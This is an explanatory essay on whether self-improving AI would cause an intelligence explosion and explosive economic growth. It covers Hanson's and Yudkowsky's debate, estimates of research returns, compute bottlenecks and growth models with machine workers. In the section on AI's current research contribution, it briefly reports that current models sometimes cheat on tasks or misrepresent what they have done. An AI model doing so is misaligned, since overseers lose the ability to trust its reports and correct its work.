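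Max More had no doubt that somebody would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly. The world already contained billions of human-level intelligences, he pointed out, and its cognitive scientists had not managed to make anyone fundamentally smarter. A fast human-level mind would have the same limited imagination as a person, and would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. A community of people could match much of its speed by dividing up the work. More thought that large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. (He also expected slow institutions to delay the effects.)

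Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. He answered that a program with all human abilities would already be well beyond human level, since it would combine them with a computer's speed and precision and could edit its own code, which no cognitive scientist can do. Programs do differ from people in this way, but a program that can edit its code still needs to know which edits would help, and More's point was that nobody knew.

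### A simple model of the loop

A simple model can represent both sides. It assumes that the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, as in Yudkowsky's argument, that research speeds up in proportion to computer speed, and that each doubling needs k times as much research as the one before. After n doublings, the next one needs kⁿ times the original amount of research, but machines do it 2ⁿ times as fast, so it takes 2 × (k/2)ⁿ years.

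| k | First four waits, in years | Total of all waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | No limit |
| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 | No limit |

Yudkowsky's illustration has a k of 1, meaning that each doubling needs as much research as the last. If the easiest improvements come first, k is above 1, but that alone isn't enough for Hanson's argument to hold, because the waits between doublings still shrink unless each doubling needs at least twice as much research as the last.

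Yudkowsky was right that a steady pace requires an exact balance, because the waits stay constant only if k is exactly 2. But a small imbalance need not cause an explosion. If k is 1.9, ten doublings take 16 years instead of 20. The value of k could also change. It might be 1.5 while researchers find easy improvements and 2.5 once they have used them up, so progress would speed up for some years and then slow down.

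The results depend heavily on the assumption that research speeds up as much as computers do. In 1998 Vinge himself suggested a way this could fail, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". The best achievable software might improve only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If research followed the same rule, it would run twice as fast after one doubling, three times as fast after two, and four times as fast after three. With a k of 1.5, the waits between doublings would be 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.5 years, and they would keep getting longer. Vinge did not claim the rule was true, but he ranked a failure to manage complex software as the second most likely future.

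The loop would also be slower if people still had to do part of the work. If they did a tenth of the research for each doubling at today's pace, each doubling would take at least a tenth of the current two years, or about ten weeks, however fast the machines became.

### Measuring how fast research gets harder

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) supplied the kind of figures Hanson had asked for. They found that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Density had doubled about twenty times over that period, so the number of researchers needed rose by roughly 15% with each doubling, which gives a k of 1.15.

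Hanson was therefore right that the design work had become much harder, but a k of 1.15 is far below 2. If research effort had doubled every time chip performance did, chips would have improved faster and faster. They didn't, because people did most of the research, and a computer that is twice as fast makes an engineer only slightly faster. The argument in Yudkowsky's later post *Sustained Strong Recursion* depends on this difference.

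Yudkowsky asked how much slower Intel's engineers would be if they had only computers from 1998. He thought it badly wrong to expect progress to fall all the way back to its 1998 rate. By 2013, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he called the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" the key issue, which is close to Hanson's earlier question.

Even fully automated chip research would have to wait for factories. Recent work therefore concentrates on AI software, which a company can improve and put back to work almost at once. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group of academics and staff from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, review the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

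They use r to measure the returns to research effort. An r of 1.5 means that, over the long run, software quality doubles one and a half times for each doubling of research effort. Once AI does all the research, better software supplies more research effort. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, so an r of 1 marks the same threshold as a k of 2.

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research, with central figures from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging their results, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last. That corresponds to a k of about 1.5 in the model above. The first doubling would take much less time than Yudkowsky's, however, because software improvements already double the efficiency of AI training about every four and a half months. Nine doublings would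 take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

The estimates of r are very uncertain. The 90% ranges for two of the three areas start well below 1, at 0.73 and 0.38, and end above 2. The data come from years when companies were also adding computing power very quickly, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from more hardware, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would make r higher.

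The average also implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with the duplicated effort that Chan and colleagues list among the obstacles. If doubling the researchers only doubled the speed and r stayed the same, the 17 months would become about 23, so this problem doesn't change the conclusion much.

Training time may matter more. The third wait in the schedule would last 2.6 months, but a large training run can take three months or more. To stay on schedule, companies would have to shorten these runs or keep improving models they had already trained.

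### Whether computing power for experiments would run short

Automated researchers could become plentiful very quickly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day, and that a researcher's daily work takes about 500,000. That would be enough for 20 million automated researchers if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. But AI researchers also test their ideas by training models, and the computing power for those tests would be harder to increase.

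Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking can replace experiments. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose thinking and computing power start out equally important, and the number of researchers rises a millionfold while computing power stays fixed. Effective research effort rises about 250,000-fold if the elasticity is 2, but less than doubles if it is 0.5.

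Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Treating computing power as the input, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which is high enough for an explosion if r is also above 1.

But the largest models were growing too, so an experiment close to their size needed more and more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. The true figure can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible,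 because human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it at one third of training computing for every company in every year. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, which makes it hard to learn from the data how companies trade researchers against experiments. They warn that the result "could be badly wrong".

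Later figures add to the doubt about Whitfill and Wu's results. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing for final training runs in 2024 and 90% for experiments. Whitfill and Wu's results would be biased if this ratio changed over the years, though a different ratio alone would not bias them. Whitfill and Wu are also co-authors of the newer paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

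How much AI could speed up its own improvement depends heavily on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. Some improvements work only at large scale, so a small test may reveal little about a frontier model. But researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and AI might get better at this, which would let researchers learn more with the same chips. More efficient training alone would not remove the need for large experiments, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and frontier models in the same proportion, and companies would use the savings to train larger models.

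Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Their 17-month calculation shows how fast the loop could run without limits on computing power and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also leaves out the computing needed for experiments and models only the replacement of human thinking. In that model, better technology lets the same chips do more AI research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks complement one another, greater efficiency helps less and less if the human share does not shrink.

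### What AI contributes to research now

By 2026 AI was doing much of the work inside the companies that build it. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that work was typical of the rest, the formula applied earlier to production implies that the people freed from it could do about 35% more of the remaining work, a useful gain but far less than a tenfold speed-up.

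Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI progress is to accelerating without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. They calculated that progress would accelerate only if each one-point rise on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

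AI is therefore already helping to improve AI, but apparently not enough for progress to accelerate without more people and chips. The 9% is a rough estimate based on engineers' own impressions. Cunningham and colleagues see signs that it is rising and do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of models, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of its results, the time horizon at first doubled about every seven months, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster pace continued, by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that take an expert several months. Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative.

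OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's own research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Current models also sometimes cheat on a task or misrepresent what they have done, so people have to intervene. A good benchmark score does not always mean that real work gets done faster.

Some parts of AI research are much easier to check than others. A program can measure whether new code trains a model faster, but somebody has to decide which ideas deserve an expensive experiment. In some situations AI already predicts better than experts which ideas will work. But if people keep making most of those decisions, they will limit how fast AI can improve itself, however well it writes code.

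Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven help of this kind to cause "growth spurts". If training requires two processes that each use half of the computing power, AI may be able to improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would become only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on improving the other. This looks rather like the breakthroughs and bottlenecks that Yudkowsky predicted, though without his final leap past human intelligence.

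### Nanotechnology without superintelligence, and the reverse

Even if AI improved itself rapidly, the economy might not grow at the same pace. In 1998 Bostrom expected nanotechnology without superintelligence to bring very fast progress by ordinary standards but no singularity, because people would still face enormous problems in designing complex machines and medical instruments. He guessed that it would take several years for most goods to come from factories using nanotechnology. Vinge agreed, and expected progress to level off as the design problems became too complex.

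Bostrom thought a singularity might still happen with superintelligence alone. He thought much that matters might change radically and soon, though he did not expect anyone to rebuild the whole planet as a computer within days. He counted thought and experience among the things that matter, so such change need not mean more houses or cars.

He didn't expect either situation to last. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. Nanotechnology would make it easy to build hardware more powerful than a brain, and he guessed that suitable software might follow within a few years. If the software proved too difficult, people could upload outstanding human brains and run them at high speed. Superintelligence would be delayed only if uploading also failed.

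So far, machine intelligence has advanced much further than assemblers, so Bostrom's second case is the relevant one. Cunningham and colleagues describe a limited version of it, in which AI becomes extremely good at optimising algorithms but improves less at other valuable work. AI software would then improve faster and faster, but economic growth would not speed up.

Chan and colleagues list atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies that an intelligence explosion might bring forward by years or decades. But they add that even AI systems with generally superhuman abilities might not speed up technology much, because someone would still have to run experiments, build supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations.

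## Growth models in which machines replace workers

Faster progress in AI raises economic growth only if somebody pays for the new machines and the machines do work that people would otherwise do. Hanson modelled these conditions in two papers in 1998. *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, from June, covers investment, and a paper from that autumn covers machines that replace workers.

### Savers, projects and races

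Hanson used "capital" to mean anything that helps to make products people want, such as a factory or a musician's skill. An economy can use its capital to make either things people consume or more capital.

People supply capital by consuming less now. They would rather have goods today than in ten years, so they want a return for waiting. If they expect to be richer in ten years, they want a higher return, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. The demand for capital comes from the projects that technology makes possible. Investors fund the projects with the highest returns first and stop when the next one would return less than savers require.

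In Hanson's graph, the supply curve starts fairly flat and then turns sharply upwards. On the flat part, the slow growth mode, people save much more when the rate of return rises slightly. Better technology therefore mainly increases saving, and human impatience keeps the rate of return low. On the steep part, the fast growth mode, savers already invest nearly as much as they ever will, so better technology can greatly raise both the rate of return and growth. Hanson placed the economy of 1998 on the flat part and thought it might be near the middle of the transition in about a century.

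A few very profitable projects would not take the economy out of the slow mode, because investors race to be first. Suppose a new kind of factory would earn 5% a year if built now, and 20% if everyone waited ten years for better parts. Nobody owns the right to build it, so an investor who waits will probably lose the chance to someone else. Somebody builds the factory as soon as it can earn the ordinary 5%, and the extra return from waiting disappears. Hanson's own example was Microsoft, which in 1998 could make many very profitable investments because it dominated personal computer operating systems. It had won that position in an earlier open race, where the size of the prize made competitors try harder.

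A technology that greatly improves a moderate number of projects may therefore leave growth unchanged, at least if investors see it coming. Growth depends on the return on the worst project anyone still undertakes. Suppose that project is a warehouse earning 5%. Assemblers that triple the profits of electronics factories will do little to raise savers' returns unless they also improve the warehouse, or create so many better projects that nobody builds it. Hanson concluded that to raise growth, a technology would have to improve almost every kind of capital, and he found it hard to see how any single new technology could do that. A machine that can do any job is a stronger candidate than most, since nearly every project, including the warehouse, employs people.

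### The four equations

Hanson's model has eight quantities. (His r is a return on money, unlike the r that Chan and colleagues use for research.)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for 1995 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | Yearly rate at which people discount the future | 3% |
| a | Risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer | 1 |
| n | Population growth | 1.4% |
| g | Growth of consumption per person | 2% |
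| r | Market rate of return, which investors receive | 5% |
| i | "Internality", the fraction of a project's total return that goes to the investor | 0.5 |
| A | Total return on invested capital, after depreciation | 10% |
| s | Fraction of the world's capital used to make more capital | 0.34 |

A discount rate of 3% halves the value of a future benefit in 23 years, or about one generation. Hanson chose this rate on evolutionary grounds, because a child carries half of a parent's genes. An a of 1 means that someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. An i of 0.5, which he called somewhat arbitrary, means that half of the benefit of a typical investment goes to others, such as firms that copy a new design.

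The four equations are:

- Supply of capital: r = p + a × g
- Demand for capital: A = A(s)
- Rental of capital: r = i × A
- Accounting: g + n = s × A

The supply equation gives the return that savers want, which rises with their impatience and with how much richer they expect to become. In the demand equation, A(s), which depends on technology, is the total return on the worst project when people invest a fraction s. The rental equation gives the part of the total return that goes to investors. In the accounting equation, the economy's growth rate equals the rate at which capital reproduces itself multiplied by the fraction of capital doing so.

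The supply and rental equations both give r, so i × A = p + a × g. The accounting equation gives g = s × A − n. Putting this into the previous equation gives i × A = p + a × s × A − a × n, and collecting the terms in A gives

A = (p − a × n) ÷ (i − a × s).

With Hanson's values, the fraction is 1.6% / (0.5 − s). As s approaches 0.5, the denominator approaches zero, so the return and the growth rate rise without limit.

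| s | Total return A | Market return r | Total growth, g + n | Growth per person, g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.34 | 10% | 5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.45 | 32% | 16% | 14.4% | 13.0% |
| 0.475 | 64% | 32% | 30.4% | 29.0% |
| 0.49 | 160% | 80% | 78% | 77% |

The paper's formula for g, s × (p − n) ÷ (i − a × s), contains a slip. When a is 1, it equals s × A, which is total growth. Growth per person is lower by n, or 1.4 percentage points.

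To pass the 30% threshold, saving would have to rise from 0.34 to about 0.475, and the worst project would have to return 64% a year in total, more than six times the 1995 figure. Investment must also benefit other people on balance (i below 1). If investors profited at other people's expense (i above 1), the economy could not reach the steep part of the curve even by investing everything.

### How Hanson arrived at 2150

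Hanson estimated the date of the change by tracking s ÷ i, which approaches 100% as the economy nears the limit. Nobody had measured this ratio, so he inferred it from past growth rates and his assumptions about preferences. Dividing the accounting equation by the rental equation gives s ÷ i = (g + n) ÷ r, where r = p + a × g. Hanson obtained 13% for 1750, 34% for 1825, 50% for 1905 and 68% for 1995. The ratio was rising by about two percentage points a decade, which would bring it close to 100% around 2150.

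The date depends heavily on the assumed preferences. A straight line through the figures for 1825 and 1995 reaches the limit in 2156. A discount rate of 2% instead of 3% would move the date to 2061, and a rate of 4% would move it to 2244. If a were 2 instead of 1, the limit would have arrived in 2007. The historical data are also thin. The 1750 figures cover two countries and those for 1825 cover seven, and Hanson warned that his estimate of growth per person in 1750 was very crude.

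Growth since 1998 has not followed the trend either. A rise of two percentage points a decade would have brought the ratio to 74% by 2025, when the model gives total growth of 4.6%, but the world economy has grown at about 3%. Slower population growth also lowers the ratio. With no population growth and 2% growth per person, it would be 40%, lower than Hanson's figure for 1905. He described a singularity in about a century and a half as "possible, though not obvious", but even that gave the extrapolation too much credit. His conditions for fast growth don't depend on the date and have held up better.

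### Why wages could rise and then fall

The June model treats all capital as the same, so it cannot distinguish machines that help workers from machines that replace them. On 30 September 1998, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson announced a model that could. He developed it in a revised paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*.

In this model, ordinary computers complement people, so cheaper computers make workers more productive and raise wages. A machine intelligence is a computer that counts as an extra worker. At first it costs far more than a person, so nobody buys one, and wages rise with output per person, as they have for two centuries. But computer prices keep falling, and eventually the machine costs no more than the person. After that, no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work, so wages fall as fast as computer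 prices.

For example, suppose a worker earns $40,000 a year, with pay rising 2.8% a year, and a machine that can do the same job costs $1 million a year to run. If the machine's cost halves every two years, it will equal the worker's pay after about eight and a half years, at $51,000. Ten years later, the machine costs $1,600 a year, and the worker's pay has fallen to the same amount.

People could still grow richer if they kept a constant fraction of the world's capital, because they would own the machines or collect the profits. Someone with no capital would have only their wages. Hanson also noted that wages could keep rising if people valued some services only when a human performed them.

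In that simple version, machines become able to do every job at the same moment. In Hanson's second version, people's advantage over computers is larger in some jobs than in others. Computers take the easiest jobs first and raise the value of the remaining human work. In one example, people's advantage is three times as large in a fairly hard job as in a fairly easy one. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22% a year, the share of jobs done by machines rises from a quarter to three quarters in four years. In that time, output per person more than doubles, but the human wage falls by about a quarter.

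Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, reaches a related result for an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of national income goes to zero. That value is an opportunity cost, or what the same chips could earn elsewhere. If chips were scarce and had many profitable uses, it could stay well above the cost of making them, and wages would take longer to fall than in Hanson's model.

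### Where the tenfold rise in growth comes from

Hanson assumed that a 1% rise in labour raises output by 0.25%, a 1% rise in computers raises it by 0.02%, and a 1% rise in all other capital, including education, raises it by 0.5%. These effects add up to less than 1%, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Hanson chose this to keep the estimates conservative. He also assumed that population grows 1.5% a year, that general technology improves by 1% a year, and that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of 34.7% a year.

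Before machine intelligence, the growth rate is the sum of the three sources of growth, divided by a term for reinvestment:

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year.

After machines replace workers, labour's 0.25 moves to computers:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year.

The 45% is an instantaneous rate, which compounds to 57% over a full year. At that rate, output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

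The top of the formula rises fivefold, because falling computer prices now make nearly all work cheaper, not just a small part. The bottom roughly halves, because the economy can now produce its own workers, so more of any increase in output goes back into production. If computer prices stopped falling once machines had replaced workers, growth would be 1% ÷ 0.23, or 4.3%, the same as before. If they halved every two and a half years, growth would be 37%.

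Two variations show how much the assumptions matter. In the first, some jobs stayed exclusively human, so human workers kept a fifth of their original importance, and output doubled every 27 months. In the second, Hanson let technology improve with experience instead of at a fixed rate. He set the rates of learning to reproduce the 16-year doubling time, but when he reduced labour's share from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time fell to 13 months. At 0.24 steady growth was impossible, and the growth rate kept rising without limit. A model this sensitive to a change of one percentage point is a poor guide to actual growth rates, and Hanson based his estimate on the fixed rate.

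A correspondent suggested that machine intelligence would also make better use of capital. Hanson replied that standard models already include such gains unless the rate of those gains changes. That rate might well change if machines took over management and research, so the fixed 1% for general technology may be too low.

Yudkowsky made a different objection the day after the announcement. He thought growth on this scale would "shatter national economies like glass" and probably lead to wars that killed a significant fraction of humanity. Hanson asked how a prediction of wars conflicted with predictions about growth, wages and population. The predictions are compatible if they describe only what the technology could do. But the model assumes that investors keep building and that their property survives, so anyone using it to forecast actual growth needs to consider war.

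### What full replacement gives by itself

A much simpler model isolates the effect of replacing workers. Machines do all the work, including making more machines, and yearly output is worth one third of the capital stock. People save 25% of output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. Capital and output therefore both grow by 0.25 × ⅓ − 0.05, or 3.3% a year, which is about today's pace even though the economy is fully automated.

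| Fraction of output saved | Yearly output ÷ capital | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.33 | 3.3% |
| 50% | 0.33 | 11.7% |
| 25% | 1 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 30% |
| 25% | 1.4 | 30% |

More saving cannot raise growth to 30% by itself, since even an economy that saved everything would grow at only 28%. Machines also have to become cheaper relative to what they produce. In an economy that depends on people, a one-time cut in machine prices raises output only once, because extra laptops are worth little when nobody is free to use them. If machines do all the work, the same cut raises the growth rate permanently, because each machine's output then buys more machines than before.

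Rapid growth does not require machines to replace workers completely. In many models, the condition is an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, which means that enough machines could eventually make up for any worker. If the elasticity stays below 1, the remaining human work limits growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion and colleagues, focuses mainly on this limit.

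### Putting a price on an artificial worker

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, modelled an economy that could invest in either ordinary capital or AI workers. Assuming no technical progress and using US figures for the labour force and capital stock, they calculated that growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the fraction of output saved.

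To estimate the cost, they started from a figure of about 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain and divided a year of such computing by what the leading chip of 2023 could do for a dollar, which gave about $15,000. At that price, saving 20% of output is enough for 30% growth, and Western countries have often saved that much. In terms of the simple economy, this means that yearly output is at least one and a half times the capital stock, compared with one third. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on workers being cheap.

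The cost estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the brain needs 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is also within the range of estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to save their entire income. But Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving time of about two and a half years for the price of computing. At that rate, the price would fall tenfold in a little over eight years, enough to offset the higher estimate.

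They also left out wear and tear, although their chip price is based on a chip lasting three years. If capital lost 30% of its value each year, they estimate that saving would have to rise to 40%, which some East Asian countries have managed. Robots for physical work would cost extra, and a rush to buy chips would raise their price. In 2023 all the world's computers could have run perhaps 100 million such workers at most, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force, so an expansion would have to begin with chip factories.

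Another difficulty is finding consumers for the output. If the number of people doubles and each makes and buys as much as people did before, the economy doubles without anyone becoming richer. AI workers may not buy anything, in which case their output adds to the economy only if each person consumes more. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology. They admit that explosive growth would be considerably harder to reach if AI did not also speed up research.

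### When the machines also do research

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, centred the argument on research. Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable, and people once were too, when more food meant more children survived. But since about 1880, people in richer countries have had fewer children as incomes rose. AI workers would make labour accumulable again.

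New ideas make growth much faster, because any number of factories can use the same design. If an economy doubles its workers and machines, it can build a copy of every factory and double its output with the ideas it already has. If its technology also becomes twice as good, output quadruples. More output pays for more AI workers, some of which do research, and their ideas raise output again.

New ideas get harder to find, which weakens this loop. Erdil and Besiroglu use a figure from Bloom and colleagues that implies that doubling research effort eventually multiplies US productivity by 2^0.32, an increase of about 25%. If doubling all the other inputs multiplies output by 2^β, growth accelerates when β + 0.32 is above 1, which requires a β above 0.68. If copying every factory and worker doubles output, β is 1, well above that threshold. A fixed supply of land or energy would lower β, but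 growth would still accelerate unless β fell by almost a third.

Accelerating growth can still take a long time to become explosive. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, with β at its maximum of 1, the growth rate g rises each year by about 0.32 × g². Growth that starts at 3.3% would take 83 years to reach 30%, and output would have multiplied roughly a thousandfold by then. It would take 21 years from 10% and five years from 20%. Research by machines therefore produces explosive growth soon only if cheap machines or heavy investment have already made growth fast.

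Davidson is unsure whether diminishing returns to research, rather than smaller families, ended the acceleration of growth he sees before 1900, but he thinks they probably did not. He also concedes that the evidence for growth models of this kind is weak. William Nordhaus ran seven tests for signs of an approaching growth explosion in US data up to 2014. Five suggested that the economy was not moving towards one, and the other two suggested that it was moving so slowly that it would not arrive until around 2100. Davidson took this as evidence against explosive growth before 2040, but not against it later in the century.

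The economists in the most thorough survey Davidson could find were more sceptical. All of them thought it at least 90% likely that average growth per person up to 2100 would stay below 5%. The survey gave them twentieth-century growth rates and did not mention advanced AI, so it is weak evidence of what they thought of Davidson's argument. He put the probability of explosive growth this century above 10%, by multiplying at least a 30% chance of sufficiently advanced AI by at least a one-in-three chance that such AI would cause explosive growth. In an appendix, he gives his own estimate as about 30%.

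Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, fixed resources, slow automation and AI that its users cannot trust, and judged each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Even if each had only a 7.4% chance of preventing it, there would be a 50% chance that at least one would, assuming the objections were independent. They are not independent, because very capable AI would help with several of them at once, so the combined chance is smaller. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and that a probability below 20% is unreasonably low.

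Proponents of these growth models had a good answer to the objection that electricity, cars and computers never raised growth to anywhere near 30%. Those inventions could not increase the supply of workers, the one major input that an economy has been unable to expand through investment. AI that fully replaced workers would remove that limit. This answer applies only to AI of that kind, so growth under today's partial automation is weak evidence for either side.

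### GATE and the missing trillions

Epoch AI later built a far more detailed model, described in *GATE* (2025), with an online version in which anyone can change the assumptions. Investment buys chips and research, which increase the computing power available for AI. More computing power lets AI do a larger fraction of tasks, with more "digital workers" on each. Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output, part of which pays for more chips. Tasks complement one another, so the ones that only people can do hold back output. As automation nears completion, the model behaves more like the simple economy above, in which machines make everything.

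Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings of a model they worked on, growth passes 20% a year when AI can do about 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it can do 50–70%. They were surprised that so little automation was enough. They then made the model more pessimistic by assuming that investors were unsure how far automation could go, that AI developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, and that workers could not move to new tasks. With all three assumptions together, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation.

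Much of this growth comes from the enormous investment in AI in the model. In the default run, AI investment in 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of the world's output, whereas Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, had commitments of $500 billion. The reasoning is that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and owners of AI that could do all their work would receive much of that. Accounting for investors' doubts and for research benefits they can't capture lowers investment only to about 15% of output.

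Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain the gap. They take it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that investors may see something important that the model omits. The second explanation seems at least as plausible, because in the same default run the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of the model, acknowledges that the model leaves out robots and lets software replace people in every task, even though many tasks would need additional equipment. The model also assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate anything, and it ignores possible shortages of training data. Other simplifications lower its growth estimates. It includes no technical progress outside AI, so digital workers never discover a better battery or a cheaper way to build houses.

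Epoch AI asked outside reviewers to criticize the model. Ben Golub, an economist, praised it but objected to its use of one fixed number for how strongly tasks depend on each other. An AI that now does routine work for an experienced lawyer may later supervise or replace the lawyer, and he suspected that many of the model's predictions would not hold after such changes. New kinds of human work might also appear, such as taking part in trials of AI-designed drugs. He also doubted that an economy accumulates digital workers, since a company can switch them on and off at will. In his view, the economy accumulates chips and algorithms. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the model from the AI side, thought it improved on earlier models by showing how earnings from automation pay for new chip factories.

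Models of full replacement can produce growth far below 30%. RAND, an American research organisation, simulated a world in which AI can completely replace workers and one in which it only assists them. Growth was higher in the first by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6, and RAND regards its results as an upper bound on the economic benefits. If the world with assistive AI grew at 3%, the average gain would bring growth to 6.8%. The simple machine economy would grow at that rate if it saved 35% of its output and the price of machines did not fall.

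## Inputs that stay scarce when others become cheap

Explosive growth in these models depends on machines taking over nearly all work and on all other inputs to production growing along with them. A bottleneck is an input that grows more slowly than the rest and so limits total output, however plentiful the others become.

Suppose a city wants to run entirely on solar power. If each gain in panel efficiency takes more engineers than the last, the city faces diminishing returns to research. If good panels are on sale but few homeowners have bought them, adoption is slow. If everyone has panels but there isn't enough copper to connect them, copper is the bottleneck, and better panels or more eager buyers won't help until someone finds more copper or a way to use less.

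Hanson stated the general argument in his June 1998 paper on explosive growth. Most production, he wrote, needs land, raw materials, energy, specialised workers and machines, information, waste disposal, distribution, advertising, courts, and regulatory approval. A technology that greatly improves one of these typically adds only a little to final output. An input that consistently improves more slowly than the others eventually limits the growth of the whole process.

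Hanson used electricity as an example. He wrote that most of what consumers pay for is transporting it, so even near-free production would have only a minor effect on the economy, at least in the short term. If a household pays $40 a month for generation and $60 for the wires, free generation cuts the bill to $60, and no further improvement in power stations can lower it. Hanson may have overstated the cost of transport, which varies from country to country, but any substantial share limits how far the bill can fall. He also expected people to find new ways to organise production and transport around cheap power, which can make a bottleneck matter less over time. For example, a smelter could move next to the power station.

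Hanson thought that computers could not speed up the training of people who understood both computers and the field that used them. Slow physical processes could also become bottlenecks because of the time they took, just as land or energy could because of their limited supply. Yet many people, he believed, had seen how fast computers were improving, assumed that the economy was basically computation and communication, and concluded that it would soon double as quickly.

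### One tenth that nobody can automate

How much a bottleneck limits growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between inputs. Suppose an economy divides its spending equally among 100 tasks. Machines make 90 of them free and unlimited, but nobody can automate the other ten.

At an elasticity of 0, the economy needs the tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. If people keep doing the ten remaining tasks at the old level, unlimited amounts of the other 90 add nothing to output. But if the people who used to do those 90 tasks all move to the remaining ten and do them equally well, each task gets ten times as many workers and output rises tenfold.

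When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output behaves like average speed on a journey in which each task is a stretch of road. If there are 100 stretches and each takes a minute, the trip takes 100 minutes. If 90 of them then take no time, the trip takes ten minutes and the average speed rises tenfold. If the traveller also covers the other ten stretches ten times as fast, the trip takes one minute and the average speed is 100 times the original.

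In general, if f is the share of costs that nobody can automate and σ is the elasticity, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)) when the remaining input is fixed in quantity. When all workers can move to the remaining tasks, it rises by (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). Erdil and Besiroglu derive both results in a different notation. For an f of one tenth, they give:

| Elasticity | Remaining input fixed | All workers move to the remaining tasks |
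| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No gain | 10-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.75 | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 1 or more | No ceiling | No ceiling |

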